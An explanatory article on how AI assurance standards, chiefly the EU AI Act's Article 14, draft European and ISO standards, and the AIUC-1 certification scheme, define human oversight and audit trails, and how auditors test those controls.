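# Human oversight and audit trails in AI assurance standards: what is required and what an auditor looks for

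## What an AI assurance standard is and how an audit uses it

An AI assurance standard is a published set of requirements that an independent party can use to assess an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Customers, insurers and regulators often cannot examine an AI system themselves, so many rely on an auditor's report or certificate instead. International standards bodies, industry associations and private companies write these standards. The European Union has also ordered a set of them to support the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

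Human oversight and audit trails recur in these standards. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its outputs and step in to prevent or limit harm. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened, in what order, and who or what was responsible. Oversight is usually treated as a matter of safety, and audit trails as a matter of accountability, which means someone must answer for what a system did. A company can easily promise either. To check the promise, auditors use a method they developed long before AI, mostly for company accounts.

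### From an aim to an auditor's conclusion

Suppose a company wants to pay only suppliers it owes. An auditor cannot test that aim directly. A requirement states something the auditor can test, for example, that a second person must approve every payment above €10,000 before the bank sends it. A control is the specific measure the company takes to meet the requirement. In this case, the accounting software holds each such payment until a finance manager has compared it with the invoice and approved it. The evidence consists of the written policy, the software's settings, the list of managers with approval rights and the dated record of each approval. The auditor uses this evidence to decide whether the company meets the requirement.

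The same chain of aim, requirement and control applies to an AI agent, which is a system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as producing text. The aim might be that the agent does customers no serious harm. The requirement might be that a person reviews its riskiest outputs, and the control might be a review queue with trained staff.

Auditors call the requirements they measure against "criteria". *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants worldwide. Under the standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the demanding requirement for AI. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar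 circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. "A human stays in control of the agent" is too vague because it doesn't specify which human, what powers they have or how fast they must act. Two auditors could check whether "a trained reviewer examines every flagged output within four hours" and agree on the answer.

If only part of a subject has suitable criteria, the IAASB lets the auditor examine that part alone, though the auditor may then have to state in the report that it does not cover the whole subject. Much AI assurance is partial in this way. For example, an auditor can report that a review queue exists and that staff work through it without giving an opinion on whether the agent is safe.

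### Design, operation and the four audit procedures

Auditors test separately whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its aim if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether people did carry it out, and whether it worked, throughout the period under audit. Both tests appear in *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of American listed companies' internal controls over financial reporting. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that do those audits. AS 2201 does not cover AI systems, but the same concepts can be applied to their controls.

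The payment control has a design flaw if an employee can split an €18,000 invoice into two payments of €9,000, because neither would enter the queue and even a diligent manager would miss them. The control fails in operation if the manager goes on leave and lends a colleague the password, or if a software update removes the hold and nobody notices for a month. In the PCAOB's tests of both design and operation, the person performing the control must also have the authority and competence to perform it effectively. This condition is especially important when the control is a human reviewing a machine's output.

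Auditors have four basic procedures for gathering evidence, which the PCAOB ranks by how much evidence each ordinarily produces:

- Inquiry produces the least. The auditor asks the finance manager how she decides which payments to approve. Her answer alone is not enough to conclude that the control works.
- Observation means watching her do it. The auditor sees the real procedure, but only for that hour, and the manager knows that someone is watching.
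- Inspection means reading documents and records. The auditor might draw 25 payments from the bank statement and look for an approval dated before each one. A sample drawn from the approvals would be useless for this purpose, as it could never turn up a payment that bypassed the queue.
- Re-performance produces the most. The auditor takes the same invoice and purchase order, repeats the comparison and sees whether the result matches the manager's decision.

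The difference between inspection and re-performance matters for AI. Suppose the log shows that the manager approved sixty payments in four minutes. An auditor who inspects the log will find sixty properly dated approvals. An auditor who re-performs the checks will learn whether the approvals were correct, but if all sixty invoices were genuine, the auditor still won't know whether the manager would have stopped a false one.

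How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk that the control fails and the consequences if it did. The factors the PCAOB lists include the complexity of the control, the judgement it requires, changes in the staff who perform it, and whether it depends on a person or runs automatically. An automated control generally carries less risk if the company also controls its IT properly, such as by limiting who can change the settings. Human review of AI outputs therefore needs a lot of testing, while automatic logging may need less if the auditor has checked who can switch it off.

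Testing a control over a longer period yields more evidence. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. A control can have some lapses and still be effective, so an auditor who finds a few missed reviews in a year has to judge what they imply about the other reviews.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 recognises two levels of assurance, so two auditors can examine the same control and offer very different degrees of confidence. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the approval control operated effectively from January to December". In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The typical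 wording is that "nothing has come to our attention" to indicate a problem.

An auditor does less work for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. The auditor may select fewer items, rely more on questions to staff and broad comparisons of figures, and do little or no testing of controls. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Because that range is wide, the auditor's report has to summarise the procedures performed, and readers need that summary to judge how much assurance the conclusion provides.

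Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test samples, much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and internal controls have limits. Using a lower level of assurance does not make up for a poor standard, since criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other.

Some AI audits do not use this scale. Bodies that certify management systems follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and their certificates carry neither label.

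### Kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" for documents with different legal force. The EU AI Act is a law that binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can fine those who break it. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. An organisation may follow as much of it as it likes, and NIST does not certify organisations against it.

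A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies, its division of responsibilities, and the way it assesses risks and corrects mistakes. Two examples are ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act, as Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

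A product standard sets requirements for the system itself. One example is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute. The European drafts prEN 18229-1, on logging, and prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, are also product standards.

A certification scheme combines a list of requirements with rules on who may audit, how they do it and what certificate follows. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is one such scheme. HITRUST, an American organisation that began with data security in health care, runs another that certifies the security of AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, bases its scheme on a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* pair each control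 with steps for the auditor. For example, if the control is a process for managing audits, the auditor evaluates whether audits take place periodically according to how critical the AI service is.

An audit of an organisation establishes different things from an audit of a product. A company could run an exemplary management system and still sell a product that nobody can stop mid-task. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces as complementary signals, each incomplete. They class both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as tools that organisations use mainly on themselves, although independent bodies do certify against the latter. Their prototype covers both process and outcomes, and they tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public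 agency. They did not try to show that a good process causes good outcomes, which in their view would take long-term studies across many fields. Management-system certification relies on that plausible assumption, but a certificate does not prove it in any particular case.

Kim and colleagues also use "audit" only for a check on outcomes after deployment and call the broader, ongoing examination "assurance". In certification schemes, an "audit" normally covers process as well.

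### How standards sort their requirements

Most standards group their requirements into domains by aim. AIUC-1 has six: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The January 2026 version contains 49 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary places human review of flagged, harmful outputs under safety. Open Cybersecurity's *Safety*, an unofficial guide, lists two controls in that domain that relate to oversight. One has people review high-risk outputs within a set time, and the other lets users pause, stop or redirect the agent. Open Cybersecurity places logging and the audit trail under accountability.

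This sorting is a convention. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, puts human oversight under accountability, next to audit trails and logging. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary also puts "oversight mechanisms" under accountability, meaning named owners and formal approvals. The EU AI Act places logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) together among the requirements that a high-risk system must meet as a product, in the same part of the law as accuracy and cybersecurity.

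A single control can also serve both aims. When a reviewer rejects an agent's refund and the software records who did so and why, the rejection prevents harm and the record allows someone to be held accountable for the decision later. AS 2201 sensibly has financial auditors choose which controls to test by whether the controls address the risk, regardless of their labels. A buyer who compares two AI standards by their domain titles may conclude that one lacks oversight requirements when it has them under another heading.

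Auditors can reach a firm answer more easily in some domains than in others. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in a largely favourable account of AIUC-1, describes safety as "incredibly opaque and subjective", which is a complaint about reliability in the IAASB's sense. Two auditors will seldom disagree about whether a log entry exists, but they may well disagree about whether an output was harmful enough to need review.

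### The EU timetable and the European standards

The AI Act divides its duties between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. The Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever their offices are (scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

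The duties on oversight and logging concern high-risk systems and do not yet apply. They were due from 2 August 2026, with a year longer for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates in July 2026:

- From 2 December 2027 the duties apply to systems in the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
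- From 2 August 2028 they apply to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the date that applies to it comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Legislators' reasons for the delay included the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

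The standards matter because authorities presume that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the matching legal requirements. This is called a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system without an outside auditor. Providers of biometric systems, however, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt. Otherwise, they need an independent body to assess the system.

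The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They have since finished one standard, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard offers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, but not with the requirements for logging or human oversight.

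Those two subjects still have only drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN". The logging draft went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. DIN (2026) took comments from the German public on the human oversight draft until 7 October. The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was further along, having reached its final draft by June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

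The quality-management standard took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission could cite the logging standard around May 2027 and the oversight standard around July, leaving providers four to seven months before the December deadline. This is an optimistic guess, given earlier delays. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how CEN and CENELEC develop the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

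## What human oversight means and what an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the main European rule on human oversight. The Digital Omnibus postponed its application but did not change its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. The Commission has not yet explained how it interprets that wording. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk, and it promises separate guidelines on meeting the requirements. The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

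A company cannot avoid Article 14 by leaving the final decision to a person. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every hiring decision, and the provider must still design it so that the recruiter can oversee it.

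### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Natural persons are human beings, so a provider cannot comply merely by having a second AI system supervise the first. Human checks before release are not enough either, because oversight must be possible during use.

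The article does not define "effectively". It could mean only that a person can step in, or also that people can catch the system's errors, which is much harder to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.

Human oversight under Article 14(2) aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A recruiter serves this aim by checking whether the ranking tool marks down older applicants, but not by checking it only to save the company money. Rejecting everyone below a certain rank without opening their applications would be a foreseeable misuse. Article 14(2) gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met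 the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. An auditor therefore needs the provider's risk assessment to know what the overseer is supposed to catch.

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure in the ranking tool might hold every rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. The provider might also tell employers to limit how many applications each recruiter reviews in a day, which only the employer can do. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market, so deployers should not have to devise their own oversight.

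Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They can understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter may need to know, for example, that the tool handles career breaks poorly.
- (b) They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
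- (c) They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean a good match with the job description or a better score than 80% of applicants, and the recruiter has to know which.
- (d) They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They can intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

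Point (b) of the Act's list requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, which they may still give in to. Some summaries suggest a stronger requirement. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure.

In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), sorts the five abilities into understanding, (a) and (c), and autonomy, (b), (d) and (e). It treats (d) and (e) as determining the level of oversight. But an overseer needs both understanding and autonomy, because a recruiter who can stop the tool but cannot tell a bad ranking from a good one won't know when to stop it.

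### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance by comparing biometric data, such as their faces, with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's camera system flags a visitor as banned, the stadium cannot turn the visitor away on that basis until two such people have each confirmed the match.

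The value of the second check depends on the reviewers working "separately". Suppose each reviewer misses one false match in ten. If they judge independently, only about one in a hundred will get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, one in ten will still get through.

*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the check fairly easy to organise. Both reviewers may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not necessarily that the second judged it independently.

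The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26(10) still bars police from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

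### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

Article 14 governs the design of the system, and Article 26 governs how the deployer uses it. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A competent recruiter using the ranking tool can assess an applicant without its help, and her training covers its known weaknesses. She has authority if she can invite a low-ranked applicant without asking permission. The article does not define "support", but it would be hard to argue that a recruiter with no time to read the applications has it.

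These conditions resemble those the PCAOB sets for people who perform financial controls. An auditor can check them by reviewing training records, job descriptions, account permissions and workloads. AESIA recommends that training end with an assessment, which gives the auditor better evidence than an attendance list.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system according to them, though Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires them to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the organisation, so an overseer who cannot suspend the system needs a quick way to reach someone who can. Banks and other financial institutions are treated as meeting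 the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Oversight can fail when the provider's measures don't work with the employer's. Suppose the provider builds a stop function that only administrators can use, and the employer trains its recruiters as overseers but gives them ordinary accounts. None of the recruiters can then stop the tool. An auditor who examines only one of the two organisations could easily miss this.

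### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Many companies describe their oversight with labels from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, the group uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system's operation. AESIA describes the third label, "human in command", as the ability to monitor the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it.

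In a benefits office, an official in the loop could change each award before the office pays it. An official on the loop would watch the awards as the system made them and step in if something looked wrong. A director in command might use the system only for renewals and withdraw it if too many families appealed.

A person in command may never look at an individual decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the legal site In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises, where the person in command checks only that the results stay within a set level of parity. If the overall figures are in order, that check will not reveal that one employee's rise is wrong.

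Article 14 uses none of these labels and does not require a person in every decision. The Expert Group thought that human intervention in every decision cycle was often neither possible nor desirable. AESIA adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be. An auditor learns very little from the phrase "human in the loop" in a company's policy, because it does not show what the person sees, what she may change or how long she has.

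### How oversight differs from approval, monitoring, controllability and feedback

A person can formally approve an AI recommendation without examining it. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) observes that many organisations can show that someone overrode an AI recommendation, but far fewer can show what that person saw at the time. Another participant, Cristina Chiorsac, argues that an approver needs enough context, understanding, authority and opportunity to exercise real judgement. These practitioners' opinions have no official standing, but they fit the Act well. Article 14(4) covers understanding and Article 26(2) covers authority, while opportunity depends largely on having enough time.

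Monitoring becomes oversight only when the person watching a system can also change what happens. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), defines its subject as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". It is for organisations of all types and covers a system's whole life cycle, whereas Article 14(1) concentrates on the period of use. Because the document offers guidance, an auditor could compare a company's practice with its advice but could not treat that advice as requirements. Its latest recorded stage is a twelve-week ballot of national standards bodies that opened on 24 November 2025.

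ISO/IEC 42105 extends an earlier document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a published technical specification, a type of document that ranks below a full international standard. It sets two conditions for a controllable system:

- The system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
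- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

The controller can be an authorised human "or another external agent", so a program that shuts down an AI system whenever its error rate passes a limit could make the system controllable with no human involved. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. An engineer can demonstrate controllability by sending the stop command and watching the system halt, but this test does not show that the deployer has anyone on duty to send the command.

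The specification also covers handing control from one party to another. A handover takes time and other resources, and each side may be unsure what the other is doing. If an AI agent stops halfway through a batch of applications and a recruiter takes over, she cannot safely continue until she finds out which applicants it has already rejected.

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It distinguishes safety from correct operation, giving the example of a system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted a credit risk. The system has failed to work as specified, but it is not necessarily in an unsafe state. The applicant may well disagree, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. An auditor who uses this definition to judge the stop function in Article 14(4)(e) should ask who would be harmed if the system halted.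 Developers may also be unable to list every state, since they cannot determine every possible output of a deep-learning system in advance.

User feedback is further from oversight. A customer who clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer tells the company that something went wrong, which may improve later answers. But the click does not change that answer or stop the system, and the customer has no authority to do either. Feedback can support oversight if it reaches someone with that authority in time to act.

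### What the draft European standard covers

The draft prEN 18229-3 is meant to turn Article 14 into requirements that providers can follow. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry by the British standards body BSI, gives the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector.

Older guides may refer readers to the wrong part of the series for human oversight. AESIA's guide of December 2025 and VDE's article of February 2026 both cite Part 1, which was then going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March, the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), recorded Part 3 as a new project under the heading "transparency and human oversight". By July, the title of Part 3 mentioned only human oversight.

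DIN sells the full draft and makes its table of contents public. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires, and the final wording may differ. One clause divides oversight measures into three categories. In their ordinary sense, the names indicate when a person looks at the system:

- In retrospective review, a person examines outputs or decisions afterwards. An official might reread a sample of last week's benefit decisions.
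- In alert-triggered intervention, the system or a separate monitor calls a person when something seems wrong. An alert might go out when the system cuts a family's benefit by more than half.
- In continuous monitoring, a person watches while the system runs, as a control-room operator does.

Another clause lists four functions that let the overseer, or "designated person", intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They correspond closely to points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). The Act does not define the verbs in those points, but the ranking tool illustrates how they differ in ordinary usage. A recruiter disregards the ranking if she puts it aside and reads the applications herself. She overrides it if she changes a rejection to an invitation before the tool sends anything. She reverses it if she withdraws a rejection that has already gone out. She moves the tool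 to a safe state if she halts it so that pending applications stay open instead of being rejected by default.

An overseer can disregard or override an output before it takes effect. She can reverse it afterwards, but only if the effect can be undone. Halting the system prevents further outputs but does not change earlier ones. A provider could offer all four functions and still leave the overseer without a useful option if she discovers a problem too late.

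Other headings cover overload and conflict, periodic review of who is assigned to oversight, training material, and limits on the risk that may remain when the provider relies on the deployer's measures. For remote biometric identification, the draft has headings on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on the independence of reviewers. In the two-person check, the first could stop a hurried employee from acting on an unconfirmed match, and the second could stop one reviewer from copying the other.

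### Reaction time

The draft has a heading for "reaction timeframe" within its clause on risk management. The underlying idea can be put as simple arithmetic. Someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. An intervention prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to take effect < time until the harm occurs.

Suppose an alert arrives 20 seconds after an error, the overseer takes 90 seconds to understand the case and decide, and the stop function takes 10 seconds. The total of two minutes is short enough if the harm would occur after ten minutes, but too long if it would occur after one. Now suppose the limit is ten minutes, several errors happen at once, and the same overseer handles the alerts one by one, starting each new case while the stop function runs for the last. The sixth case is finished after nine and a half minutes,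 just in time, but the seventh takes eleven minutes, which is too late. A company that times its overseers on single alerts will therefore overestimate how well they cope with several at once.

The three categories of measure mainly affect how quickly a person notices a problem. Continuous monitoring can be the quickest, but it occupies someone all the time. An alert takes less of a person's time, but it only helps with problems that the automated monitor can detect. Retrospective review can take days or weeks, so it mostly prevents a repeat of the harm unless the first decision takes effect slowly. A provider can also delay the output's effect to give the person more time to intervene.

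The draft has a separate heading for the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so it evidently provides for systems that act too quickly for a person to step in. Article 14 does not seem to excuse such systems from oversight. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to the measures a provider builds into the system, while the duty in Article 14(1) to make effective oversight possible has no such exception. If nobody can intervene in real time, the provider will need another measure, such as a limit that a person sets in advance.

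### Three cases

#### An insulin pump that doses within seconds

One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump. A fault in the device distorts the blood readings, the system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects the insulin. Here a doctor could have intervened before the injection, but a pump that measures and doses automatically within seconds would leave no time for that.

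Retrospective review of an insulin pump cannot prevent the first wrong dose, but a doctor who reads the week's records can correct the settings before the next one. Continuous monitoring is hardly practical for a device worn day and night, and even an attentive observer would see the dose only as the pump delivered it. No one can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it.

An alert may still give the patient enough time to eat sugar or call for help, because insulin lowers blood sugar over minutes and hours after the dose. This works only if the patient is awake and able to respond, and if the alarm does not depend on the faulty sensor. In AESIA's example, the readings that cause the wrong dose could also prevent the alarm from sounding.

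A more dependable measure is a maximum dose that a doctor sets beforehand and the pump cannot exceed. VDE includes built-in constraints that a system cannot override among the provider's duties. It is debatable whether a dose limit is human oversight or an ordinary safety feature, since nobody intervenes when the pump doses, but it keeps a wrong dose small enough for a later alarm or review to be useful. The stop button also needs careful design, because a patient who depends on the pump will come to harm if it simply stops. A safe state might be a fixed background dose with an alarm.

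#### A clerk who approves benefit decisions without reading them

A clerk receives every proposed benefit decision before it takes effect and can change any of them, but she approves them all unread. She is in the loop, and the system may offer everything in Article 14(4). Although she has plenty of time before the harm occurs, she doesn't use it for oversight.

Who has to fix the problem depends on its cause. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 42 in a seven-hour day. If her office sends her 200, it has not given her the support that Article 26(2) requires, and more training will not help. If it sends her 30, the cause is more likely to be poor training, boredom or misplaced trust in the system, though her approvals would look the same in both situations.

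Retrospective review can work here because a benefit decision takes effect slowly. A second official could reread a sample of decisions before the payment date, including refusals, which are easy to overlook because no money leaves the account. The office can reverse a wrong refusal by paying the family later, but a late payment will not undo an eviction, so the review has to happen before the rent is due. Alerts could reduce the clerk's workload by sending her only the unusual cases, but any error that looks normal would get through.

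In AESIA's example of an automatic aid system, officials receive figures on how accurate the system's predictions are and how consistently it treats similar families. These figures can reveal patterns that a clerk would not see in single cases. Applicants receive a plain-language explanation of why the system refused them. Families have good reason to read it carefully, but a complaint prevents harm only if it reaches an official who can change the decision in time.

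#### An agent whose email cannot be recalled

Suppose an AI agent that handles job applications sends an applicant an email that cannot be recalled. An overseer can no longer override the message, and halting the agent stops only later ones. ISO/IEC TS 8200 warns that some side effects of a change in a system's state cannot be undone, and an email that the applicant has already read is a clear example.

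How long an overseer has to act depends on what the email contains. If the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, a recruiter who notices the same afternoon can apologise and reopen the application, even though the email cannot be recalled. A daily review may be quick enough if the job is still open. If the agent attaches another applicant's medical report, that applicant loses their privacy as soon as the recipient opens it, and a later review cannot restore it.

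For the second kind of email, the overseer has to act before the agent sends it. A recruiter could approve each message, but she may end up approving them unread, like the clerk. A more selective design holds all messages for ten minutes and flags those with attachments for her to review. Ten minutes is enough only if she is at work and has few alerts, so a flagged message she has not reviewed by then should stay in the outbox. In the forum discussion that Phiri started, Royce Priem asks whether a decision was still reversible when someone overrode it. An auditor can test this by having the agent prepare a harmless email with an attachment, asking the recruiter to block it, and checking whether it arrives.

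## Human review and intervention controls in certification schemes

The EU's oversight duties will not apply before December 2027, but auditors already examine human oversight under several voluntary schemes. One is AIUC-1, which a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC accredits the firms that audit against AIUC-1 and retests the agents itself every quarter between annual audits.

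The scheme gained several backers and users in 2026. In July the Cloud Security Alliance began to let certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI suppliers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In November the accounting-software company BlackLine announced that it had earned AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a service that combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave.

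### Choosing which outputs a person sees

Two of the twelve requirements in AIUC-1's safety domain concern oversight. C007 covers flagging high-risk outputs, and C009 covers feedback and intervention. Most of the others cover preventing and testing for harmful outputs. AIUC divides requirements into smaller controls and marks each as core or supplemental. A company's measures "should" include the core controls and "may" include the supplemental ones.

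C007 calls for "an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review", according to myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a copy of the requirement from 2 April 2026. The copy marks all of C007 as optional, with a frequency of every 12 months. That status may have changed, since AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls on 15 April, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, and another revision was due on 15 October. A buyer who relies on C007 should ask which version the auditor used and whether the auditor tested C007 at all.

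The first core control is a written definition of high-risk output. The company draws it from its risk taxonomy, the list of harms it must compile under a separate requirement, C001. For a bank's customer-service agent, the definition might cover any reply that recommends moving more than €10,000, gives legal advice or discusses a customer's debts. The typical evidence is a policy setting out these triggers. Examples on myctrl.tools include thresholds for financial advice, medical, legal and safety topics, and harm to the company's reputation.

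The other core control is automated detection, which can take several forms:

- A keyword list flags replies that contain certain words. The bank might list "guaranteed return", but this would miss "you can't lose money on this".
- A set of if/then rules flags replies that meet stated conditions, such as an amount above €10,000.
- A classification model gives each reply a risk score, and the system flags every score above a threshold.

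As evidence, the company can show the auditor a screenshot of the detection code, a configuration file or a system response that includes a risk score. This evidence shows the control's design better than its operation. A screenshot proves that the rule existed when it was taken, but the rule may have been off for the rest of the year. An auditor can learn more by making the agent produce a reply that meets the written definition and checking whether it is flagged. The auditor should also sample replies that the detector did not flag.

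The threshold needs particular attention. If the bank lowers it, the detector catches more dangerous replies but also sends reviewers more harmless ones. A manager under pressure can shrink the queue by raising the threshold. The configuration file would still look normal, and only its change history would show that the threshold had been raised.

### Whether anyone reviews the flagged outputs

The review itself is a supplemental control in the April copy. A company may assign reviewers, set out how they escalate difficult cases, track how long flagged outputs wait and document each decision. Typical evidence includes target response times, the settings of a ticketing system that tracks pending reviews, and a runbook (a set of working instructions) that names the reviewers.

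A company could therefore cover both core controls by defining high-risk outputs and detecting them automatically, without assigning anyone to read them. An auditor could reasonably object that a flag nobody reads is not "for human review". But the company could reply that it had put both core controls in place, and that the standard makes the workflow supplemental.

Shorter summaries make C007 sound stricter than it is. LatticeFlow AI paraphrases it as flagging outputs for "timely human review and intervention", and Open Cybersecurity includes a review workflow with a defined SLA (service-level agreement), here meaning a promised response time. The main wording in the April copy includes neither "timely" nor "intervention", and response-time targets appear only among the examples of evidence for the supplemental control. A buyer who has read only a summary may expect the company to have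 set a deadline, although it was not required to.

C007 also concerns flagging, and nothing in the April copy requires the system to hold a flagged reply until someone has reviewed it. The customer may therefore have moved the money before the reviewer opens the case. AIUC-1 separately requires companies to prevent harmful outputs automatically, so the human review mostly catches what the automatic filters miss. The auditor has to ask whether the system holds flagged replies for review, because whether the review prevents harm depends on it.

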